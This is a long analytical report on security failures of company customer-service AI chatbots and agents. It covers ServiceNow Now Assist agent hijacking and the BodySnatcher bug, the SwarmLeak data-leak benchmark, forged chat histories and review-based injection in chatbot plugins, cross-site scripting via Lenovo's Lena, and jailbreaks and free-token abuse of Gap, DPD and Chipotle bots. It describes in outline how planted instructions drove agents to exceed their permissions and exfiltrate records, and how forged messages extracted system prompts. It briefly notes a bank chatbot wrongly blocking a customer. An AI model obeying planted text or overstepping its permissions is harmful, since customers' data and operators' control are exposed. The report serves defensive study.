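ServiceNow sells a platform on which companies run their help desks, and its AI product, Now Assist, supplies agents that read and sort the tickets. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security firm AppOmni, published two findings about it within roughly two months. One resulted from how ServiceNow had chosen to set up its agents and the other from a bug, but news coverage can make them sound alike because in both an outsider or junior user ends up with an administrator's powers.

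AppOmni described the default settings of ServiceNow's agents in November 2025. Costello tested them with ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection turned on. He created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called a more powerful agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records outside the company and to give a user administrator rights.

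Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. The administrator started this one, so the agents acted for the junior user with an administrator's permissions, which made them confused deputies like Tymshare's compiler. Three default settings let the harmless agent find the powerful one: the underlying models supported agent discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined one team, and every newly published agent was visible to the rest of its team.

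ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". No patch was coming, so each company had to change its own settings, for example by putting powerful agents on separate teams or requiring a person to approve their actions. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but companies can use both remedies without it.

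Costello named the authentication bug BodySnatcher. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same secret on every customer's system. Anyone who had the secret could pass as any user by supplying that user's email address, with no password or second factor.

Costello judged this a fairly minor problem by itself. An impostor could send messages to support staff in someone else's name but never saw the answers. The AI agents made it serious, because one that came with the product could create almost any kind of record. Costello posed as an administrator and got that agent to create an account with full administrator rights, which would have given access to everything the company stored on the platform.

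The agent asked for confirmation before acting, but it asked Costello, who was posing as the administrator and could simply agree. Human approval, which he had recommended a few months earlier as a defense against planted text, works only if the right person is asked to approve.

BodySnatcher worked because the software around the agent accepted a stranger as the administrator. The agent then carried out what looked like an administrator's request, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model. Like the flaw at Instagram, this was a missing check. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had fixed it by changing the secret and removing the powerful agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the vulnerability, gives a severity of 9.3. It also includes a January 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists exploitation as "none".

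For most companies, the bug was easier to deal with than the default setting. ServiceNow installed the update on the systems it hosts, so those customers didn't have to do anything. To change the default, someone at each company had to know that the agents could recruit one another, and Costello found that users often didn't realise their agents were on a team.

### How often models give up a record

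Measuring how often models leak data requires controlled experiments rather than demonstrations. CRMArena-Pro, an early example published by Salesforce AI Research in 2025, tested agents built on models that are now old. It gave them sales and service tasks in a simulated company's CRM, along with requests for confidential information that they should have refused. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless they were instructed to protect confidential data. Adding such instructions made them refuse more often, but frequently made them somewhat worse at their ordinary tasks.

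*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, though in workplace group chats rather than customer chats. Its 24 scenarios are set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In one, agents representing hospital staff discuss why a referral for home care has failed. The agent under attack can look up its assigned patient and may discuss the problem, but its instructions forbid it to post any of five protected fields, such as the patient's name or record number. The attacker is another AI model that poses as a colleague and uses one of seven approaches, such as time pressure or an offer to swap information.

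Each model faced a single attacker in 168 conversations, one for every combination of scenario and approach. A conversation counted as a leak if the model posted at least one protected field.

| Model under attack | Developer | Retrieved protected data | Leaked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | 100% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 95.2% | 58.9% |
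| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 64.3% | 0.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 9.5% | 0% |

GLM 5.2 retrieved protected data in 108 conversations (third column) but disclosed any in only one, where it revealed a single field. The agent had permission to consult its record for the task, so retrieval broke no rule. An audit that counted every retrieval as a leak would have wrongly flagged the other 107 conversations.

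Once a chatbot has retrieved a record, it may still leak it in a later reply. In one conversation, Nemotron looked up the record, withheld it in two replies and posted all five fields in the third. When Nemotron did leak, it seldom revealed only one detail. Across all its conversations with a single attacker, its first disclosure contained an average of 85.4% of the protected fields.

The experiment mainly tested whether four attackers who coordinate in private do better than one. They did not, at least with the same computing budget. Four attackers got GPT-OSS to leak in 44.6% of conversations, compared with 58.9% for one. Farajidizaji and colleagues tried only one way of organising the group, so another might work better, but there was hardly any room for improvement against the weaker models.

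These percentages don't carry over to a shop's chatbot. A colleague with a plausible reason to ask may be more persuasive than an anonymous customer. But the attackers could not invent emergencies or claim authority they didn't have, and real attackers would do both. The tools were also more restrictive than those in Zenity's replica. Each tool returned only the agent's own assigned record, so even Nemotron could not leak more than one person's data per conversation.

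### Whether better models are enough

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was in 2025. All five models in SwarmLeak had a policy against disclosure and comparable tools, yet the worst leaked records in almost every conversation and the best in none. An operator that switched from the worst to the best would prevent most of the leaks without changing its database. Commercial models from the leading developers were not tested and might do as well or better.

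It is hard to tell in advance which model will leak less. GPT-OSS has four times as many parameters as Muse Glimmer, going by their names, and leaked in more than half its conversations. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a 2026 model and did worst. The settings also differed somewhat, since Muse Glimmer reasoned before answering and Nemotron had reasoning turned off, but GLM had it turned off too and leaked only once. An operator would have to test the model it plans to use, with its own instructions and tools, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

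As with the attacks on GPT-5-Mini, the chance of a leak grows with repeated attempts. If each conversation had an independent 1 in 168 chance of a leak, which is GLM's observed rate, an attacker would have better than even odds after 117 conversations (1 − (167/168)¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). The true rate could be several times higher or lower, since the estimate rests on a single leak. Muse Glimmer never leaked in 336 conversations, including those with four attackers, but Farajidizaji and colleagues calculate that this result doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%.

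For a chatbot that serves the public, narrowing access is the better protection, because the chatbot usually needs only the record of the person it is talking to. If the order tool can open only Nadia's orders while she is logged in, she can't get her neighbour's address from it, even if the model protects data as poorly as Nemotron. This depends on the login being sound, as BodySnatcher showed, but a company can test a login check far more thoroughly than it can test whether a model will withhold private data.

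Verifying a customer's identity is harder by email, because the sender hasn't logged in and the "from" address is weak proof of identity. According to Zenity, McKinsey's agent used customer data to fill in missing details before forwarding a request to a representative. It didn't need to be able to email anyone outside the company to do this. Zenity's messages might still have fooled an agent without that ability, but the records would have gone to an employee.

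Assistants used by employees are harder to secure because employees often need, and are entitled to, many customers' records. A sales representative comparing this year's deals is one example, so limiting the assistant to the employee's own permissions would not have stopped ForcedLeak. According to Poireault, Zenity's attack on Salesforce required text from outsiders, a way to show links or images, and access to sensitive data. An operator can try to keep these separate. For example, the assistant doesn't need to search the rest of the CRM while summarising a lead from a public form, or to load images from the web while comparing deals.

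Some useful jobs need all of them at once, such as answering a new lead with prices based on similar customers. For these jobs the operator does depend on the model to ignore planted instructions, so a better model is worth paying for. Bargury, whose company sells protection for agents, thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to solve the problem, and told Mitchell that hijacking an agent "is not a vulnerability you can fix". He may be too pessimistic about the models, but the history of Salesforce's lead forms gives his view some support.

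Farajidizaji and colleagues recommend limiting which fields an agent can read and checking its outgoing messages for protected data, but they tested neither measure. Their results show that a confidentiality policy in the prompt is not enough for four of the five models, but not how much protection a check on outgoing messages would add. Such a check could easily recognise a record number in a chat reply. Data hidden in a DNS lookup would be harder to detect, and the check would have missed the Einstein attack, in which the assistant sent no data.

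## Flaws in the chat window, the plugin and the hosting platform

The vendor's software labels each piece of text for the model, stores the conversation, displays the replies and runs any code the operator has added. A mistake in this software can make the model's training to rank instructions ineffective, and the model developer usually can't fix the mistake.

### Conversation histories that visitors can rewrite

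The vendor can store the history of Nadia's conversation with Larkfield on a server or in Nadia's browser, which then sends the whole history back with each new message. Storing it in the browser is safe only if the server checks the history it receives, because visitors can change anything their browsers send. A visitor could insert a reply in which the chatbot agreed to redirect a dispatched parcel, or a message labelled as coming from Larkfield itself.

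Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for this fault in their 17 plugins. Seven work only with WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten work on any site. The researchers left out larger products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these risks. Each plugin leaves recognisable traces in a page's code, so they searched for those traces in the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive covering 38.3 million web domains. They found 10,417 websites with these traces, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, the chatbots on 125 of them answered.

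Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, had the browser send the conversation history and never checked that it was genuine. Seven accepted both forged operator messages and forged chatbot replies, while the eighth accepted forged chatbot replies but not forged operator messages. Operators were unlikely to notice the forgeries because the plugins' dashboards did not show them.

The researchers then tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked on 1%, a forged operator message on 56% and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. In total, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed their instructions in at least one test. The researchers couldn't compare the results with the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if it had at least three sentences that read like operator instructions. Most of what the chatbots revealed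 was harmless, since 76% of the prompts were close copies of known templates. But strangers could write to real companies' chatbots with the operator's authority.

Kaya and colleagues explain that changing only a sentence's label, from "user" to "system", has a large effect because instruction hierarchy training taught the model to resist the sentence in a user message but did not cover it in a system message.

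A vendor can prevent this by keeping the history on its server. It can also sign each genuine message by attaching a code computed from the text with a secret key. If a visitor changes the message, the code no longer matches.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a flaw in the chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, and quotes at length from a report that the security firm Pen Test Partners published that December. The chatbot's filter signed messages that passed its check, but the server verified only the latest signature. A visitor could therefore send a harmless new message along with an altered older one, and the model would treat both as approved. Ross Donald, who found the flaw, used it to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

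Eurostar's spokesperson told the newspaper City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk". City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* also reports that Eurostar called the chatbot an experimental service. Donald's findings largely support the company, as he said the prompt injection had not exposed other users' data. However, the server also accepted made-up conversation numbers, which might have let one visitor's text appear in another's chat. Pen Test Partners did not try to open other people's conversations, so it could not say whether this would have happened. Neither account mentions an attack on real customers.

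Eurostar handled the report worse than it handled the flaw. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Pen Test Partners wrote to the company on 11 June 2025 and got no answer until it found Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar had outsourced its reporting process in the meantime and had no record of the warning. At one point it suggested the researchers were blackmailing it. Eurostar told City AM that it had addressed issues from early testing "promptly", which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Pen Test Partners did confirm the fixes before publishing.

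### Reviews with the rank of operator instructions

A forged chat history affects only the forger's own conversation, but text planted on a website can affect every customer whose question causes the chatbot to retrieve it.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could automatically collect text from the operator's website so that the chatbot could answer product questions. In tests, they took all the visible text without separating the operator's descriptions from customers' reviews. Seven then gave this text to the model as a system message, which has the same rank as the operator's own instructions. Only one used the low rank that model developers intend for outside material.

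Kaya and colleagues measured how many shops were exposed, without planting anything themselves. They picked 100 online shops at random from those with working chatbots on the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 replied with details from the reviews.

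Of the 100 shops, 13 were already giving their chatbots text that strangers could write. An attack might have failed at some of them, because the model could have ignored a planted instruction. But the number exposed was probably higher than 13, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The sample covered only one plugin.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

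Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of these faults in a simulated shop, built from 35 product pages of a company that sells water bottles. They tested 11 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4
- **Google:** Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro

In one attack, the visitor tried to get the chatbot to write computer code, which would give him free use of a model the shop pays for. In another, he tried to get it to misuse a notification tool by sending a link of his choice to a channel everyone in the company could read. The researchers ran each attack ten times with each of three system prompts. The loose one had no firm rule against unrelated tasks, the strict one forbade them, and the strictest also explicitly forbade coding.

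They summarise the result as a success rate of 25 to 100% for unauthorised tasks such as coding when the plugin let attackers use a higher rank, against 0 to 25% when it kept the ranks separate. These ranges are approximate, as the averages show:

| Attack and system prompt | Forged operator message (OpenAI models only) | Forged chatbot reply (all models) | Ordinary customer message (all models) |
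|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Coding, strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Coding, strict and naming coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Tool misuse, loose | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Tool misuse, strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Tool misuse, strict and naming coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, at the start, so the second column covers just the five OpenAI models. Those five never wrote the code when the request came as an ordinary customer message, but with the loose prompt, the false label alone made them write it 98% of the time.

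The stricter prompts stopped the coding attack when it came in an ordinary customer message, and weakened it when the attacker forged a higher rank. They did not stop tool misuse, which became more common in the forged conversations. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the system prompt and the instructions for a tool need separate protection. This makes sense, because a rule against writing code doesn't restrict which channel the model can send a notification to.

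The 37% for tool misuse by ordinary customers averages widely different rates across models. Google's three models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and OpenAI's models hardly ever did. All 11 models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between labels is more likely to hold, since newer models still depend on the vendor's software to identify who wrote what.

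The researchers also tested a planted review that told the chatbot to search the web for a rival's bottles and show the customer the links. It worked least often when the software labelled the review as tool output, but still succeeded in about 5 to 10% of runs with a strict system prompt. Other placements succeeded up to five times as often. Some plugins paste retrieved text directly into the system prompt, and several of the more capable models did worse with this placement. With the loose prompt, o4-mini followed the review in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, but GPT-4o-mini in none. Kaya and colleagues suggest that models which follow the system prompt more closely also follow any text pasted into it.

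### Two prototype defences and the vendors' replies

Storing the history more safely doesn't help against planted reviews or misuse of tools, so Kaya and colleagues built a defence for each. UGCBuster uses a language model to find user-generated content on a web page, from signs such as usernames, dates and comment threads, so that the operator can keep it away from the chatbot. On ten real shopping sites, with three pages from each, it found the right parts and wrongly flagged one other, at about five cents a page. This was a small test of whether UGCBuster can find reviews. If the operator excludes them, the chatbot can no longer tell Nadia what other gardeners thought of the trimmer.

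For tools, the researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions to include explicit limits, such as using only the channel the operator had chosen. Attack success fell by 40 to 75%, which is a large drop for a few added sentences, but many attacks still succeeded. The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2026 security conference noted that nobody knows how well either defence would withstand attackers who adapt to it. For the notification tool, ordinary code could enforce the limit completely by fixing the channel in advance, so the model could not choose another.

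Kaya and colleagues told all eight vendors in October 2024 that chat histories could be forged, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin moved the history to its own server and adopted stricter prompts by December, which protected about half of the 8,000 websites. The vendor of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' setups rely on modifying messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other vendors had not fixed the problem when the researchers wrote up the study.

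The researchers also told the two largest vendors about the risk from reviews, and neither acted. That flaw is harder to fix without limiting the automatic collection of website text, which the vendors sell as a convenience.

### Replies that run as code in the browser

A browser runs the code it finds in a web page, so websites normally convert what visitors type into a form that the browser will only display. If a site skips this step, an attacker can put code into a page that someone else opens, which is called cross-site scripting. Chatbot developers can easily overlook this danger because a chatbot's reply seems to come from the company rather than a stranger.

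Lenovo's customer service chatbot Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had this fault. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), published in August, describes how its researchers made Lena include web code in its answer by sending a single message that began as a question about a laptop. Lenovo's system saved the answer with the code intact. The attacker could then ask for a human. When a support employee opened the conversation, their browser would run the code and send out a session cookie, the data that keeps someone logged in.

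With that cookie, an attacker could use the employee's account without a password. Cybernews reported capturing active session cookies, but said only that an attacker might be able to read customers' current and past chats. Its researchers also thought an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, though they did not try. Handing a chat to a person is a common safeguard for requests a chatbot shouldn't handle, but here it would have exposed someone with more access to the attack.

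Lenovo said it had assessed and corrected the flaw, and thanked the researchers for letting it do so "without putting our customers at risk". CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier.

Eurostar's chatbot also ran code contained in its replies, but in Donald's tests the code ran only in his own window, so an attacker would have gained little from it. The fault would have been as serious as Lenovo's if an employee or another customer had opened the same conversation.

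Cybernews found the same weakness in the website chatbot of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots. SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* lists Sony, Domino's and Hyundai among Yellow.ai's clients. That doesn't show that the clients' chatbots were vulnerable, and according to CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, Yellow.ai stressed that its production systems have different security settings.

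The well-known remedy is to encode the model's output before displaying it, which turns any code into harmless text. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the security foundation OWASP, recommends this and advises developers to treat the model like any other user. Encoding works whatever the model writes, so Lenovo did not need a model that could recognise the attack.

### Chatbots that shared one workspace

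Google's Dialogflow CX is a platform for building customer service chatbots. Developers can add their own code to a chatbot, for example to check what a customer has entered, and Google runs that code on its servers. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by Varonis, the security firm that found the flaw, reports that the added code of all chatbots in the same Google Cloud project ran in one shared environment. Code from one chatbot could replace the program that ran the code of all the others.

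An attacker could then read conversations with all these chatbots and make them send messages he had written, such as a request to log in again. A customer would have had no reason to doubt it, since it came from the company's real chatbot.

The flaw exposed chatbots only to others in the same project, a workspace that a Google customer sets up. Different companies could have been exposed to one another only if they shared a project, for instance because an agency ran all their chatbots in one. The attacker also needed permission to edit at least one of the chatbots. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this limits the threat to a dishonest insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. But it also warns that the permission, which looks like a right to edit content, allowed its holder to run code. A company might well have given it to people who only wrote the chatbot's replies.

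Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Neither company knows of any real attack. This is only moderately reassuring, because Google's logs recorded edits to the chatbots but not the replacement of the shared program.

A Google spokesperson says in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the problem is "fully mitigated" and that customers don't need to do anything. Varonis, however, writes that both companies recommend checking past edits for anything suspicious. Customers don't have to install a fix, but only they can tell whether they approved an old edit.

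Dialogflow CX had another serious flaw in the same period. *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a missing authorisation check that could let some logged-in users take over a whole project. Google patched the flaw in March 2026.

### Old web faults and what the model adds

Many security specialists would call these familiar web faults rather than harms of AI. Unchecked input, unsafe display and poor isolation are older than language models, and chat software can have them even if nobody deceives a model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59902* (2026) reports that NICE Chat let an attacker put web code into emailed transcripts through the customer name fields. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025) describes how an uploaded file could run code in the browsers of other Tawk Live Chat users.

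The objection is right about Dialogflow CX, because the attack did not involve the model and could have taken over a scripted chatbot in the same way. Lenovo's case is less clear-cut. Encoding the replies would have stopped the attack, but the model turned a customer's message into a reply that Lenovo's software trusted.

Using a language model makes the most difference when chat histories are forged. A customer who alters the history of a scripted chat may change little more than what appears on his own screen. A forged message can change what a language model does next, because the model takes the history as input. Ordinary security checks missed this problem. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study had each accumulated more than ten published vulnerabilities of the usual kinds, yet according to Kaya and colleagues, the failure to check the history went unnoticed for nearly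 two years.

The model also limits how much a repair can achieve. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection. The plugin experiments give his argument some support. Even when the software labelled an ordinary customer's message correctly, some models misused the notification tool every time, while others never did.

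David C also fears a repeat of the database attack, which researchers described in the 1990s and which peaked around 2010, after the weakness it exploits had become part of many websites. Chatbot plugins may be on a similar path. Eurostar's flaws did limited damage because its chatbot could only answer general questions. By April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin in the study began to support tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots using them. Forty-two had tools that their operators had built, and the descriptions suggested order lookups, database access and password recovery. The researchers did not test these tools because that could have changed real companies' systems. The vendor had already fixed its handling of forged histories, but its plugin still gave text from customer reviews the same rank as the operator's instructions.

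## Getting a company chatbot to produce prohibited or off-topic material

Customers have got company chatbots to swear, discuss sex toys and write computer code without forging a chat history. They used the ordinary chat window, and often they only had to ask.

### Developers' rules and operators' rules

Model developers forbid some content in every product built on their models, such as sexual material involving children or help with violence. An operator can forbid much more in its own chatbot, such as swearing, politics, praise of a rival or help with homework. Most of this additional content is acceptable elsewhere, so a general assistant that writes a rude poem on request is working as intended.

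Model developers enforce their own rules by training models to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and cutting off companies that break the rules. OpenAI suspended a toymaker whose talking bear had discussed sexual fetishes. It said in a statement quoted by 80 Level that its rules protecting minors "apply to every developer using our API" (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models). But no model developer will enforce Larkfield's ban on discussing rival hedge trimmers, so Larkfield has to do that itself or pay its vendor to do it.

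Press reports often miss the difference between off-topic and prohibited material. When the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot answered coding questions, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) called it a benevolent example of jailbreaking, although no model developer forbids coding help. An operator that believes such reports might pay for a model that is better at refusing dangerous requests and find that it still answers coding questions.

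Some reports also include cases with no manipulation. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) discusses Olive, the chatbot of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, alongside a chatbot that a customer had provoked into misbehaving. In February 2026, Olive started talking about its mother unprompted. According to CX Foundation, Woolworths thought the cause was probably scripting that people had written to make Olive more personable, and the company removed that scripting.

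### The DPD chatbot

Ashley Beauchamp, the customer in the University of Sydney's comparison, was a musician in London trying to find a parcel in January 2024. The chatbot of the delivery company DPD couldn't help him or connect him to a person, so he began asking it for other things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that it told him a joke, wrote a poem about its own uselessness, swore, and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part, though the chatbot seemed to be back within days.

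The chatbot broke only DPD's own rules here. It had mentioned a rule against swearing before it swore, which suggests that the instruction was present and the model stopped following it when asked. But this is weak evidence, because models sometimes cite rules they were never given. If the update had removed the instruction, Beauchamp had no restriction to get around.

An earlier case was more dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes* describes how a recipe chatbot from the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE, based on GPT-3.5, suggested poisonous dishes when users didn't follow the rules.

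### Four layers and their weak points

Four kinds of safeguard can stop unwanted output, and they cover different content.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Developer-forbidden content | Operator-forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model developer | Main defence | Little help |
| System prompt | Operator | Some help | Main defence in simple chatbots |
| Input and output filters | Developer, vendor or operator | If built for it | If built for it |
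| Topic limits in software | Vendor or operator | Some help | Strong, if narrow |

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline certain requests, but less so when they differ from those it was trained on. Fictional framing exploits this by asking for dangerous information as part of a story, so the request resembles ordinary creative writing. Refusals can also be less reliable in less common languages, because models see less text in them and developers usually have fewer safety examples for training and testing. In a long conversation, someone can approach a forbidden subject in small steps that each look harmless. The model's earlier answers stay in its input and make the next step seem like a natural continuation.

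The system prompt has the same problem with long conversations, and an operator can't list in advance every subject to forbid. Larkfield might forbid politics and swearing but not think to forbid tax advice.

A filter is separate from the model, so a message that manipulates the model doesn't automatically get past the filter. But a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a request spread over several. A word list misses anything phrased differently, and a filter built for English may do badly in other languages. OpenAI combines refusal training with filters and later detection of abuse, and has been improving how its safeguards handle context across conversations.

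Topic limits sort messages before the model answers them. Larkfield's software could recognise questions about orders, deliveries and products, and send a fixed reply to everything else. Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, recommends that companies "enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt". A stricter version restricts the chatbot to approved answers, which takes a lot of work. CX Foundation describes a bank whose 15,000 help articles were so poor that it had 50 of its best service staff spend three months rewriting the answers.

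A sorter can still misjudge a message that mixes a permitted subject with a forbidden task. Chema Alonso, a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare, demonstrated this at a security conference in Prague on a chatbot meant to recommend comics. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, reports that the chatbot refused his direct request for computer code but complied when he made the request look relevant to comics. Alonso complains that companies monitor the questions sent to chatbots but neglect the answers. He is right in this case, because a simple output check could detect that a comics shop's chatbot was about to send computer code.

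### Gap, Amazon and two software firms

In December 2025 someone got the chatbot of the clothing retailer Gap to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The Information reported that Sierra, the startup that provides the chatbot's platform, apologised. Sierra's head of communications said the same person had attacked the chatbots of more than a dozen clients. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, she claimed that Sierra's abuse detection had stopped every attempt except those on Gap, whose safeguards had been "inadvertently misconfigured".

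If this is accurate, the safeguards worked well where they were switched on. But the number comes from the vendor and leaves out how many messages the attacker sent and how skilled they were. Someone could have run a quick test before launch by asking the chatbot a few questions it should decline. Nearly all the topics reported in the Gap case are ones a general model will discuss with an adult, so this was mainly a failure to enforce Gap's rules.

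A reporter for The Information then got off-topic answers from two other chatbots without using any tricks. The chatbot on the website of Glean, which sells AI search, recommended two or three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which sells tools for software developers, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose. The second answer is closer to what a developer might restrict, but both companies seem to have left their chatbots open to any subject.

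Amazon has had a similar problem with a chatbot that answers questions about product reviews. 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* found that the chatbot recommended racist books and wrote a job application with invented experience. Recommending racist books is worse for a shop than discussing history, because the shop may sell the books and the recommendation appears under its name.

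### Free use of a company's model

Real visitors have also got free coding help from company chatbots at the operator's expense, as the attackers in the plugin experiments tried to do. In March 2026, people discovered that Chipotle's ordering chatbot, Pepper, would write computer code. CX Foundation reported that month that Chipotle had stopped Pepper from engaging in irrelevant conversations, but that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still doing unrelated tasks.

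Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window for Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, communicated with the company's server and built a way for other software to use the chatbot. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to a popular coding program and invited people to do the same with other companies' chatbots. Chipotle changed its system to block this use of Pepper.

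Commentators disagree about the cost. CX Foundation thought Chipotle risked spending significant sums, while Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor interviewed by Gizmodo, said Chipotle's costs "aren't meaningfully affected". Neither gave a figure. Lev-Aritz is probably right about curious visitors who ask for a few lines of code, but a coding program is different because it can send whole files and run the model many times for one task without anyone typing. Alonso's demonstration likewise made the comics chatbot available to other users as a general service, which he thinks could interest criminals looking for AI tools.

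The lawyers didn't consider off-topic use alone serious hacking. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to copy the project, and Dezendorf told Gizmodo that it was "definitely not legal".

Operators can limit the expense without a court ruling or a better model. Larkfield could cap the length of messages and the number each visitor may send per hour. Someone might still get a free essay, but a coding program sending requests to the chatbot would soon reach the cap.

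### How well current models resist

Developers mostly publish tests of how well their models follow the developers' own rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests. In longer conversations, the model did about as well as its predecessor.

A model can do well on average and still fail often on one subject. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports harmless replies to 97.84% of forbidden requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for nearly all the difference, and Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of them. The results barely varied across seven languages, but these were all major ones, such as Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so a company can learn little from them about how the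 model would respond to customers who write in Welsh or Somali.

Jailbreak tests are harder because they add a deliberate attempt to get around the refusal. In OpenAI's tests of requests for help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol less than a year earlier. OpenAI says Astra is also more robust over longer exchanges. The increase in refusals is large, but OpenAI was testing its own models and the tests covered only one subject.

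A newer model isn't always more resistant to jailbreaks. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* notes that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on one of OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, also attacked GPT-5.2 for about half an hour when it came out in December 2025. D'Angelo's summary of the assessment gives a 78.5% success rate for an automated attack that used several messages. The model has since been replaced, but an operator whose vendor changes models without notice could still end up with a chatbot that is easier to jailbreak.

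These results only partly apply to company chatbots. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its own app, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the bare API that other companies use. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that companies using the API add comparable safeguards. NeuralTrust also reports that Opus 5 is more easily misled by requests presented as fiction or roleplay.

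Many company chatbots may also run on cheaper models than the ones developers advertise most, and the evidence on how well these resist manipulation is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model from June 2026, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Guo and colleagues showed with GPT-5-Mini that extra training can make a cheap model fairly resistant. Still, an operator can't infer a cheap model's resistance from an expensive model's results.

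Even a perfect score on the developers' tests wouldn't have helped Gap much. A model that never explains how to build a bomb may still discuss sex toys in a clothing shop's chat window, because its developer didn't train it to avoid them there. Strict system prompts are more relevant to this problem. In the plugin experiments, they kept ordinary customers from getting code.

### Customers blocked by mistake

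Stricter safeguards also turn away people with ordinary questions. In January 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) described a bank's chatbot that objected to part of the bank's name. According to CX Foundation, a human employee later answered the customer's question and said the chatbot was due for improvements.

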